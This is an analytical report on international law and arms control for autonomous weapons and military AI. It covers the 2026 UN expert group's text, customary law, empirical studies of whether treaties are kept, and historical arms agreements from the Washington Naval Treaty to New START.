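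The order of the words "control and human judgment" matters. Israel objected that the wording in earlier drafts, "human judgment and control", could suggest that a person must supervise the weapon throughout its operation. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel argued that people can also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. Britain supported the new wording because control can include technical and organisational measures as well as human ones. According to Italy's summary of the adopted text, people may exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly. The text could therefore permit a weapon that nobody monitors after launch.

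France said the result confirmed the two-tier approach, but the tier of prohibitions contains little new. The draft from the previous December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which is unlawful with any weapon. It also barred states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. Just before the final text was adopted, Türkiye stated that "must" in the text reflects only duties that each state already has.

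The adopted version is also weaker than the drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. Human Rights Watch adds that the text refers only to humanitarian law, where earlier versions referred to international law as a whole. The chair's account of the passage on human judgment is slightly broader and mentions "international law applicable in armed conflict". International law as a whole includes human rights law, which could matter if police used the same weapons outside a war.

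In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, the ICRC had called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but said governments had to keep the passage on predictability and traceability. One of the two additions it proposed was its ban on weapons that target people, including those triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The ICRC could hardly imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously risk attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

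The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to its normal route. A weapon programmed to attack the bus might not detect the change. The July draft contained neither the ban nor the restriction, and the chair mentioned neither when he summarised the final text.

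If governments adopted the September elements unchanged as a protocol, most of its rules would repeat what the law already requires of states. The new protocol would still add something for states such as the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye, which are not parties to the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions and so are not bound by its duty to review the legality of new weapons. A protocol that included the ICRC's two additions would go much further.

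### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of relying on existing law argue that its rules on protecting civilians already apply to anyone who uses an autonomous weapon, and that they also forbid weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. They think a special treaty would be redundant where it repeats these rules, and that any rules it added might do harm. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

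Singapore objected on practical grounds to one proposed wording, which would have people remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. An air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Singapore added that an attack's legality depends on the effects its planners could expect, and that the law does not require perfect prediction.

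The ICRC supports a treaty, but it agrees with some of this. It told the September session that existing law requires people to be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects in each attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. It therefore concluded that the draft's control measures, such as limits on the area and duration of an operation, were all required, though their details could vary. Canada concluded that the measures were neither existing obligations nor a list that every state must follow in full. Two governments that intended to obey the same law could therefore require very different things of their officers.

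The United States conceded part of the point after the text was adopted, saying the group had needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a state should repeat its legal review after modifying one. The second question is especially hard for AI because a software update, or learning during use, can change how a weapon identifies targets without changing anything an inspector would see on the outside.

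Unpredictable systems also make it harder to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. An officer who approves an air strike does this shortly before the attack, but one who activates an autonomous weapon for six hours has to do it without knowing when, where or what the weapon will attack. Existing law requires the officer to take feasible precautions, but does not specify how reliable the weapon must be or how long it may search. The ICRC acknowledged that the draft measures also contained no precise limit on area or duration.

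So the military powers are right that existing law applies, but how it applies to human control and unpredictable weapons remains unsettled. A treaty is only one way to settle this. The United States proposed that governments exchange information on how they comply, and India wanted the group to discuss how each country carries out the agreed elements. Exchanges like these might bring countries' practices closer together. They could not create the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because existing law treats enemy soldiers who are still fighting as lawful targets. Governments that want a binding ban need a new legal rule.

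### States that stay out

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but one of its rules can bind other states too if it becomes customary international law. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it and accept that the law requires them to.

In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for a treaty rule to become customary law. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed using a rule from a 1958 convention, which West Germany had signed but not ratified. The court held that the rule did not bind West Germany. It said a treaty rule can become custom within a short time only if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform, and includes the practice of states "whose interests are specially affected".

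Major military powers can argue that they are the "specially affected" states because they build the weapons. Countries whose people face attack by such weapons have at least as good a claim to that status. The International Law Commission's *Draft Conclusions on Identification of Customary International Law* (2018) supports this wider reading, explaining that the phrase does not refer to a state's relative power. Even on that reading, a court would struggle to find virtually uniform practice if the leading users of autonomous weapons continued to use them. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons suggests the same. The court found no specific customary ban, partly because a number of states had long relied on nuclear deterrence. UN resolutions condemning the weapons did not change this, since many states had voted against them or abstained.

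A state can also escape a new customary rule by objecting clearly and persistently while the rule is forming. Russia's statements against new restrictions could serve as such objections. Türkiye went further and put on record that accepting the September text did not mean acknowledging the provisions as settled custom, and that the text should not become the basis for a treaty. American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), so American practice would also count against a customary ban.

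Custom is therefore unlikely to bind the states that most resist a new prohibition. Persistent objection does not exempt a state from the few fundamental norms that allow no exceptions, such as the ban on genocide, but states are far from giving a ban on autonomous weapons that status. A non-binding text might sometimes do more than a treaty to establish custom. If the United States, Russia and China all accepted a particular reading of existing law and followed it, their conduct would be stronger evidence of custom than a treaty that all three rejected. The September text could help to establish custom in this way, although statements like Türkiye's limit its value.

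A treaty might still affect outsiders without binding them, as supporters of the landmine treaty say it did by making the weapon disreputable. Drafting can partly address the fear that a treaty would put its members at a disadvantage against outsiders. Under Article 7 of the CCW, when one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it remain bound towards each other. This implies that they need not apply it to the outsider, unless the outsider accepts and applies it too. If Poland had joined a protocol restricting the use of autonomous weapons and Russia had not, Poland could use the restricted weapons against Russia as far as other law allowed. This arrangement would not help Poland if the protocol banned making or owning the weapons, because Poland would have none to use.

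### Combining binding and voluntary parts

Governments can use a treaty for some commitments and a declaration for others. Switzerland, which wants a binding instrument, told the preparatory meeting in September that it was open to combining legally and politically binding elements.

The CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war (2003) is a precedent for combining binding duties with voluntary good practice. The binding duties are mainly to clear unexploded munitions after a conflict, record where they might be and protect civilians from them. A technical annex contains voluntary good practice for manufacturing, storing and testing munitions so that fewer fail to explode. The United States, Russia and China have all joined, so rivals have accepted a binding instrument of this kind. However, many of its duties apply only "where feasible" or "as far as practicable", and clearing old munitions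 after a war is a much smaller sacrifice for an army than giving up a useful weapon during one.

The binding part of a treaty on autonomous weapons could contain the prohibitions and the duties to exercise human judgment and conduct legal reviews. A voluntary annex could describe methods of testing and training, which will need revision as the technology changes. This division would answer the American complaint that treaties are slow to update. It would also let states accept a duty to test before they agree on what adequate testing involves.

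It is difficult to decide which measures should be binding and which voluntary. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that some observers objected to the draft the chair presented in January 2026 because it recommended legal reviews, testing and training instead of requiring them. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked governments to delete the opening phrase of the section on measures over a weapon's life, which described them as additional to states' legal obligations, so that the measures could become obligations too. Military powers could just as easily press to move human control into the voluntary part. Members could later agree to make some voluntary practices binding, but each state would have to consent to the new obligations.

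## Statistical studies and survey experiments on whether binding promises are kept

States that ratify a treaty may behave better than other states because the treaty changed them, or because only well-behaved states chose to join. The political scientist Jana von Stein asked in the title of a 2005 article whether treaties "constrain or screen". This selection problem affects any attempt to learn from past treaties whether a binding instrument on military AI would work.

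Suppose 100 states consider banning a type of autonomous weapon. Eighty don't want the weapon and join the treaty, while the other twenty want it, stay out and build it. Comparing members with non-members would make the treaty look effective, even though it changed no state's behaviour. The same comparison can also understate a treaty's effect. States with dangerous neighbours may be both the most eager for a treaty and the most tempted to break it, which could make a useful treaty look worthless.

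The problem is worst for shallow agreements. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, whose work on enforcement Fearon cites, argued in 1996 that high compliance need not mean much cooperation, because an agreement that requires little is easy to keep. Perfect American compliance with the 2023 Political Declaration would provide almost no evidence about the declaration's effect, because its terms matched existing Pentagon policy. The same would be true of a treaty that only repeated existing law.

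Researchers try to correct for selection bias by comparing members with similar non-members, or a state's conduct before and after it joins. Neither method fully accounts for a government's private intentions, which affect both whether it joins and what it does afterwards. The main studies of war compare states that ratified a treaty with states that did not. They do not compare a treaty with a political declaration of the same content, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether making a pledge legally binding changes what states do.

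### Ratification and retaliation in war

The laws of war are a hard test for any promise, since the parties are already at war and no higher authority can stop them. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) concluded that ratification by both enemies strengthens reciprocity, meaning that each side's conduct follows the other's more closely. A later book draft, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), sets out the evidence in detail.

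Morrow split each war between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the 1991 Gulf War into pairs of enemies. Morrow and a team of assistants then judged how each side treated the other on eight subjects, including prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing and chemical and biological weapons. They scored how serious and how frequent the violations were, and grouped the results into four levels of compliance. In the 947 cases with direct evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% none.

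The raw figures give little support to the idea that ratification improves conduct:

| Compliance | Both enemies had ratified | One or neither had ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 42% | 39% |
| High | 34% | 30% |
| Low | 17% | 24% |
| None | 7% | 6% |

Compliance was full or high about seven percentage points more often when both sides had ratified. Morrow considers this difference small but suspects that it hides a larger effect. If joint ratification makes each side more willing to retaliate in kind, it will deter some violations but make the fighting worse when deterrence fails. These two effects could partly cancel out in an average.

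Morrow used a regression to estimate how one side's compliance varied with its enemy's, controlling for the subject, the balance of power, the intensity of the war and whether each side was a democracy. When both sides had ratified the treaty, each responded 28% to 162% more strongly to the other's compliance, depending on the comparison, and full compliance was somewhat more likely.

Each side's conduct influences the other's, so a simple regression like this one will exaggerate how strongly either responds. In a companion chapter, Morrow replaced the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction based on other variables, a standard way to remove this distortion. Joint ratification still roughly doubled the response. But the correction does not deal with selection. Two states that both ratified a treaty on prisoners may already have been more willing to treat prisoners humanely before either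 signed it.

Morrow's own theory allows for this, since it treats ratification as a signal that a state intends to comply if its enemy does. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the finished book, Chilton says this implies that treaties matter because they reveal what states want, not because they change it. On this view, pressing a reluctant government to ratify would be a mistake, because its ratification would then reveal little about its intentions. This would apply to Russia if campaigners shamed it into joining a treaty on autonomous weapons.

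Chilton gives the example of German prison camps in the Second World War, where about 4% of Western prisoners died, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, but the Soviet Union had not. The contrast fits Morrow's theory, but Nazi racial ideology would have made the treatment of Soviet prisoners far worse in any case, and no regression can separate the two causes in a single war.

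### What one-sided ratification did

If the United States' allies joined a treaty and Russia did not, only one side in any war between them would have ratified it. Morrow's data include 106 such cases, counting each subject within each pair of enemies separately. Average compliance was worst in these cases, even lower than when neither side had ratified. This seems to support the military powers' fear of one-sided restraint.

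The result weakened when Morrow controlled for other differences, including how closely the two sides' conduct matched. One-sided ratification then went with slightly better conduct overall than no ratification. States may also have declined to ratify because they expected to fight brutally, in which case the treaty did not cause the poor record. The data do not show that a treaty among allies would make a war with an outsider worse, but they give little reason to expect it would restrain the outsider.

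Democracies that had ratified the relevant treaty committed fewer violations than those that had not, even when the enemy had not ratified. Non-democracies that had ratified behaved better only when the enemy had too, presumably because they then expected retaliation. If the same pattern holds today, ratification by Russia or China would do little to restrain them unless their likely opponents also ratified and could respond to a breach.

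Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of any group, including non-democracies that had not ratified. Part of the reason is aerial bombing. Democracies ran most of the large campaigns, and because no treaty on bombing ever entered into force, all of it counts as conduct by states that had not ratified. Leaving bombing out reduces the extra violations by about a third. The remainder suggests that democracies do not reliably follow humanitarian norms they have not accepted as law, which is one of the better arguments for making rules on military AI binding. But the same pattern would appear if democracies avoid ratifying rules they expect to break.

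Signing a treaty without ratifying it had no significant effect. A signature alone is the closest thing in these data to a political declaration, but the comparison is imperfect, so the finding may not count against voluntary pledges. A government that signs but never ratifies has often met opposition at home or changed its mind, whereas one that endorses a declaration has done everything the declaration requires.

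### Which rules states kept

Compliance depended more on what a rule covered than on ratification. It was best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians, with a gap of roughly one full level on Morrow's four-level scale. Morrow explains the ranking by who can break each rule. Soldiers cannot use poison gas unless their commanders issue it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. When individuals can commit violations on their own, the enemy cannot easily tell whether a violation reflects indiscipline or policy, and retaliation can escalate.

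The record on chemical weapons is probably not quite as good as it looks. Morrow assumed that every state could have acquired them, so a state that had none and never thought of using any counts as fully compliant. The data also record no use wherever specialist histories mention none. Even so, the explanation is plausible, and it has different implications for different rules on autonomous weapons. A ban on a type of weapon would resemble the ban on gas in that governments decide what to buy and issue. Limits on how long a weapon may search, or over what area, would depend on decisions by many junior officers. Because software can also fail, an army whose ambulance was hit by an enemy drone would have to work out whether the cause was an order, a careless operator or a software error in identifying the target.

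The effect of joint ratification also appeared to vary across these subjects. Four of them leave individuals the least scope to act: chemical and biological weapons, ceasefires, bombing and conduct at sea. On these four, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases when both had ratified and in 37% when neither had. Once one side had broken such a rule, joint ratification did not improve conduct. Part of the gap may reflect the mix of subjects, since no bombing treaty was in force and all bombing cases therefore fall in the unratified group.

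First violations tended to come early in a war. The daily risk fell by more than half within the first month, which suggests that states quickly break a rule when they see an advantage in doing so. Once one side had committed a violation, the other had almost a five-sixths chance of committing one within five days, although the data cannot show that it was retaliating. Morrow also examined 17 cases in which a state committed frequent, serious violations early in a war even though the model predicted that it would comply. In at least 11, breaking the rule favoured that state even if the enemy responded in kind. For example, Italy bombed Ethiopia in 1935, and Ethiopia had too few aircraft to respond in kind. Reciprocity therefore offers little protection to a country that cannot match its enemy's weapons, whether or not both have ratified the treaty. A state with a large lead in military AI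 would likewise have little to fear from retaliation in kind.

All of this evidence stops in 1991 and leaves out civil wars, which Chilton notes have since become more common than wars between states. Nearly every country has now joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so membership no longer shows which states mean to comply. Each score also summarises a whole war, and for obscure conflicts Morrow sometimes relied on a single sentence in a history book. The main patterns still held when Morrow gave more weight to the better-documented cases.

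### Why another study found no effect

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that parties to the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians intentionally than other states did. The result held for democracies and for wars in which both sides had joined the treaties. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars and when they fought for expansive goals. Valentino and colleagues conclude that governments kill civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

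The researchers measured the number of civilians each side deliberately killed, and used a regression to compare states that had and had not ratified. They split the world wars into separate fronts, then repeated the analysis without those wars in case they dominated the result. The result did not change, either in that test or when the researchers counted a state's own ratification instead of requiring both sides to have ratified.

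Valentino and colleagues disagree with Morrow in large part because they studied only the killing of civilians, the subject on which Morrow also found the worst compliance. A system based on retaliation should do least here, because civilians usually cannot retaliate and an army may gain by attacking them. Morrow's favourable results come from pooling this subject with others, such as gas and ceasefires, on which restraint is easier to maintain.

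The measures also differ. A death toll depends heavily on the size of a war and each side's strategy, while Morrow judged conduct against a legal standard. Valentino and colleagues tested whether ratification lowered the average number of deaths, but Morrow's strongest result is about how closely enemies' conduct moved together. Both can be right if ratification makes each side more likely to match the other's conduct, good or bad. Morrow's raw averages also show little difference with ratification.

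The two studies disagree about democracies. Morrow found that ratification restrained them, but Valentino and colleagues found that it did not, at least in the deliberate killing of civilians. The narrower study deserves more weight on this subject, because Morrow's result for democracies combines all eight subjects and partly reflects the unusual legal position of bombing. The ICRC's main reason for wanting a treaty on autonomous weapons is also to protect civilians, so the narrower study's finding is discouraging for the treaty's supporters. However, that finding concerns deliberate killing, and many of the proposed rules are meant to prevent accidents and careless attacks. An army has less reason to resist such rules if it gains nothing from the deaths they are meant to prevent.

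A treaty might also work through countries that are not in the war. *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War* covers the same years and argues that states kill fewer civilians when their allies and trading partners have ratified treaties that forbid it. A government with such partners has more reason to fear sanctions. If this is right, a treaty on autonomous weapons could restrain a rival that never joined, provided the rival depended on members for trade or arms. That would put more pressure on China than on Russia, which has already lost much of its trade with Europe. But states don't acquire partners at random, just as they don't join treaties at random. Those that trade mainly with law-abiding states may be less likely to massacre civilians for other reasons.

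### The nuclear treaty

Arms control is a closer parallel than the laws of war because it limits what states may build in peacetime. The most studied case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

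The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's impressive record could partly reflect which states chose to join. India, Israel and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons and never joined, while a large share of the members had neither the means nor the wish to build them.

Statistical work has not settled whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits proliferation. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected 13 quantitative studies of the treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. These studies overlap because they draw on the same small group of countries that ever sought the bomb. With so few cases, a study can easily miss a real effect.

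Even a clear result would not show how much legal obligation itself matters. Supporters of the NPT argue that it works partly by reducing uncertainty about what other states are doing and by making the consequences of cheating worse. Its members must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, so its record is weak evidence about how a protocol on autonomous weapons would work without inspections.

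### Treaties in other fields

In a review published in 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues found 224 quantitative studies of treaties of every kind and pooled 82 of them, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, humanitarian crises, human rights, the environment and maritime issues had no measurable effect when the studies were pooled.

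Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Enforcement here means penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort, which is a serious challenge to the case for a CCW protocol with neither a court nor penalties.

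The challenge is weaker than the headline result suggests. To combine studies of child labour, pollution and war, the reviewers converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This measures how strong the evidence for an effect is, not how large the effect is, so a tiny change measured in many countries can score higher than a big one measured in a few. The finding about oversight also combines very different arrangements. Evidence about committees that read governments' human rights reports is of little use for judging inspections with sensors at a missile factory.

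Enforcement also can't be copied easily from trade to weapons. A state expelled from a trade agreement loses access to markets, so it has a reason to stay and comply. A state expelled from a ban on autonomous weapons would simply be free to build them. To deter a breach, members would have to withhold something else the state values, such as advanced chips or arms sales, and they can do that without a treaty.

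The review also found signs that treaties achieve less when more countries negotiate them, possibly because each compromise weakens the text. The CCW is an unpromising forum by this standard, because it has many parties and requires consensus. The finding is a reason to prefer agreements among smaller groups, though it does not show that outsiders will later join them.

The review conflicts with Morrow's finding that only ratification counts. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps do. If so, a political declaration could provide much of a treaty's benefit. But governments often change their laws shortly before they sign because they have already decided on a new policy, and this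 would produce the same pattern. For rules that apply between enemies, Morrow's finding is the more relevant evidence.

### Public opinion and broken promises

Ratification might restrain democracies because voters punish leaders who break the law, or because democratic governments are in the habit of obeying it. Morrow says the historical data fit both explanations. Survey experiments can test the first, and they avoid the selection problem.

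A researcher could describe the same act, such as an army's use of an untested autonomous weapon, to everyone in a survey. A random third of respondents would read that the act broke a treaty, another third that it broke a political declaration, and the rest would read about neither. Because the groups would be assigned at random, a difference in approval between them would measure the effect of legal form on opinion. This comparison isn't possible in any of the historical studies.

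Survey responses are still weak evidence that a government would show restraint in a war. Respondents are told that their government broke a promise, whereas a real government would deny the breach or say that the enemy had broken the rule first. People who object to autonomous weapons in the abstract may also accept them if a rival has them or if the weapons would save their own soldiers. An experiment that did not mention a rival would probably overstate how much voters care about the law.

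Foreign opinion can also matter. Lupu and Wallace (2024), in *The Laws of War and Public Support for Foreign Combatants*, examine whether people in powerful democracies are more likely to approve of foreign forces that obey humanitarian law. The answer is important for a force that needs Western money or weapons, but a major power that arms itself has much less to lose from Western disapproval.

Results from American or European voters cannot be carried over to Russia or China. Morrow notes that an autocrat depends on a much smaller group of supporters than an elected leader does, and that these supporters are less likely to suffer when the enemy retaliates. Repeating the survey in Moscow or Beijing would only partly help, because some respondents would hide their views from a stranger asking about the army, and even honest disapproval might not threaten the leadership. A Russian or Chinese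 government considering a breach would have more reason to worry about retaliation from opponents and trading partners than about public disapproval.

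## Past arms agreements between rival powers

Rivals have limited their weapons many times, sometimes while planning for war with each other, so distrust alone does not rule out an agreement. It is harder to tell whether making agreements binding helped. Morrow's regressions average over many wars, while individual cases also show how each side checked on the other and what its leaders wanted when they kept or broke an agreement.

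### Battleships after the First World War

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all enlarging their fleets, and the American and Japanese navies had plans for fighting each other in the Pacific. In February 1922 the three countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, it also barred all five countries from starting to build new ones for ten years.

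Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's in return for a promise by the United States and Britain not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Without them, an American fleet sailing to attack Japan would arrive weaker. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, American code-breakers were reading Japan's cables during the talks, which helped the American negotiators judge what Japan would accept.

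The treaty did not provide for inspections. Each government had to tell the others when it started and finished a replacement ship, and how big the ship was. This was enough for battleships, since no shipyard could hide one. The navies scrapped their ships exactly as the treaty directed, and governments cut naval spending. Competition then moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. Foreign observers could count cruisers but not weigh them, and both Japan and Italy built some well over the 10,000-ton limit. Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, also limited the number of cruisers.

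Many Japanese admirals had resented the ratio from the start. Weeks after Prime Minister Hamaguchi forced the London treaty through, a gunman shot him, and opponents of the treaties gradually took control of the navy. In 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, which ended the treaty for everyone. In January 1936 its delegates walked out of talks on a successor treaty, after Britain and the United States refused to allow Japan an equal fleet. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, the British and American governments were also to blame, because they no longer thought the limits essential to their security. By then governments were building warships to help their economies, although they had once cut naval spending for that purpose.

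Japan left legally. The treaty's binding form gave the other powers two years' warning, which was useful, but it could not make Japan stay.

### The biological weapons ban and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty that bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

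The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business while developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

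A legal obligation therefore did not restrain a government that wanted the weapon and expected to hide it. By later accounts, some Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating, and without inspections they had no good way to learn otherwise. Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the visits would expose military and commercial secrets and still fail to catch cheaters. Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict between openness and secrecy.

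Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of past weapons restrictions for a Washington think tank, rate the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions". That rating is fair if success is measured by how many countries have biological weapons, but the Soviet violation matters most to anyone worried about a powerful rival.

### Rules for warships at close quarters

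During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. Their aircraft flew low over each other's ships, and crews aimed guns at each other. Either navy could have started a battle by accident. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which was binding but did not need a Senate vote.

The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to use agreed signals before manoeuvring, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It did not limit the number or type of ships. Neither navy needed inspectors, because each could see what the other's ships were doing. Officers from both sides met every year, away from the press, to review incidents and complaints.

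Serious incidents became less common, though they did not stop. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the agreement outlasted the Soviet Union. Its main weakness became clear in 1988, when two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans were asserting a right to sail through waters that Moscow claimed, and the Soviet navy wanted to show that it objected. The rules worked best when neither side wanted a collision, as the coordination model would predict.

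The agreement is also the closest of the six cases to something the United States and China could do with military AI. Scharre and Lamberth suggest similar rules for how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels and how armed autonomous systems should signal that they are about to use more force.

### The missiles of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles could reach their targets with little warning, which gave each side a reason to fire early in a crisis. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. The Soviet Union destroyed about twice as many as the United States.

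The treaty was binding and allowed far more checking than any earlier agreement between the two countries. Inspectors visited bases, watched missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent post outside one factory in each country. The ban covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones. Both armies gave up some useful weapons as a result, but inspectors did not have to find out what was inside each warhead.

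The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Russia began to complain in 2007 that the treaty did not restrict China. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Russian tests of banned missiles came to light in 2012, and the United States formally accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied violating the treaty. Both countries suspended it in early 2019, and the United States withdrew later that year.

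One explanation for the collapse is that inspections had stopped, so Russia thought it could develop a banned missile unnoticed. Another is that a treaty between two powers no longer suited either of them once China had a large missile force. Both explanations are consistent with the timing. In either case, the legal remedy did not restore compliance. The United States responded to what it considered a serious breach by leaving the treaty, which it could also have done if the agreement had been only a political promise.

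### The pledges of 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its short-range nuclear weapons on land and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar pledges, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were public statements made without a treaty, inspections or exchange of data.

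Both governments had reasons to act quickly. The Soviet Union was breaking up, with nuclear weapons in several of its republics, and a treaty might have taken years. The weapons had also become much less useful to the United States, whose nuclear artillery in Germany was meant to stop an invasion by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that had dissolved that July.

Thousands of weapons left service on each side, and by the middle of 1992 Russia had brought home the tactical weapons from the other former republics. This was one of the largest nuclear withdrawals ever, and it relied only on voluntary pledges, as the 2023 Political Declaration does. However, American officials later said Russia had not kept all its promises. Nobody outside the Russian government can say exactly how many weapons it kept, because the pledges gave no one a right to inspect.

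### New START before and after its expiry

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. It also capped each side at 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and at 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that the two sides carried out 18 inspection visits a year before the Covid-19 pandemic. They also exchanged data, took disputes to a joint commission, and promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means they used to monitor each other.

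Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty, blaming Western support for Ukraine, but promised to stay within the caps, and the United States did the same, according to Breaking Defense (2026). For its last three years, New START worked much like a political pledge that each side monitored from a distance. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, and American officials became less sure what Russia was doing. In their compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, they wrote that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for parts of the year.

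In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's caps for another year after the treaty ended, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Trump then called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a better one, DW reported. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, told a UN disarmament meeting that a treaty with only one nuclear rival was no longer appropriate, according to RFE/RL.

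Washington wanted China to join, but China had little reason to do so. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. An equal cap near the American level would let China build thousands more warheads, and a much lower one would require deep American and Russian cuts. Unequal caps would legally hold China to a smaller arsenal than the other two, as the Washington Naval Treaty had held Japan to a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States.

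It is unclear what the United States and Russia agreed after New START expired. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. Within a week Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026). In July Gennady Gatilov, the Russian ambassador to the UN in Geneva, complained that the United States was ready to put stored warheads back into service, but conceded that it had not officially announced any increase (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Гатилов*, 2026).

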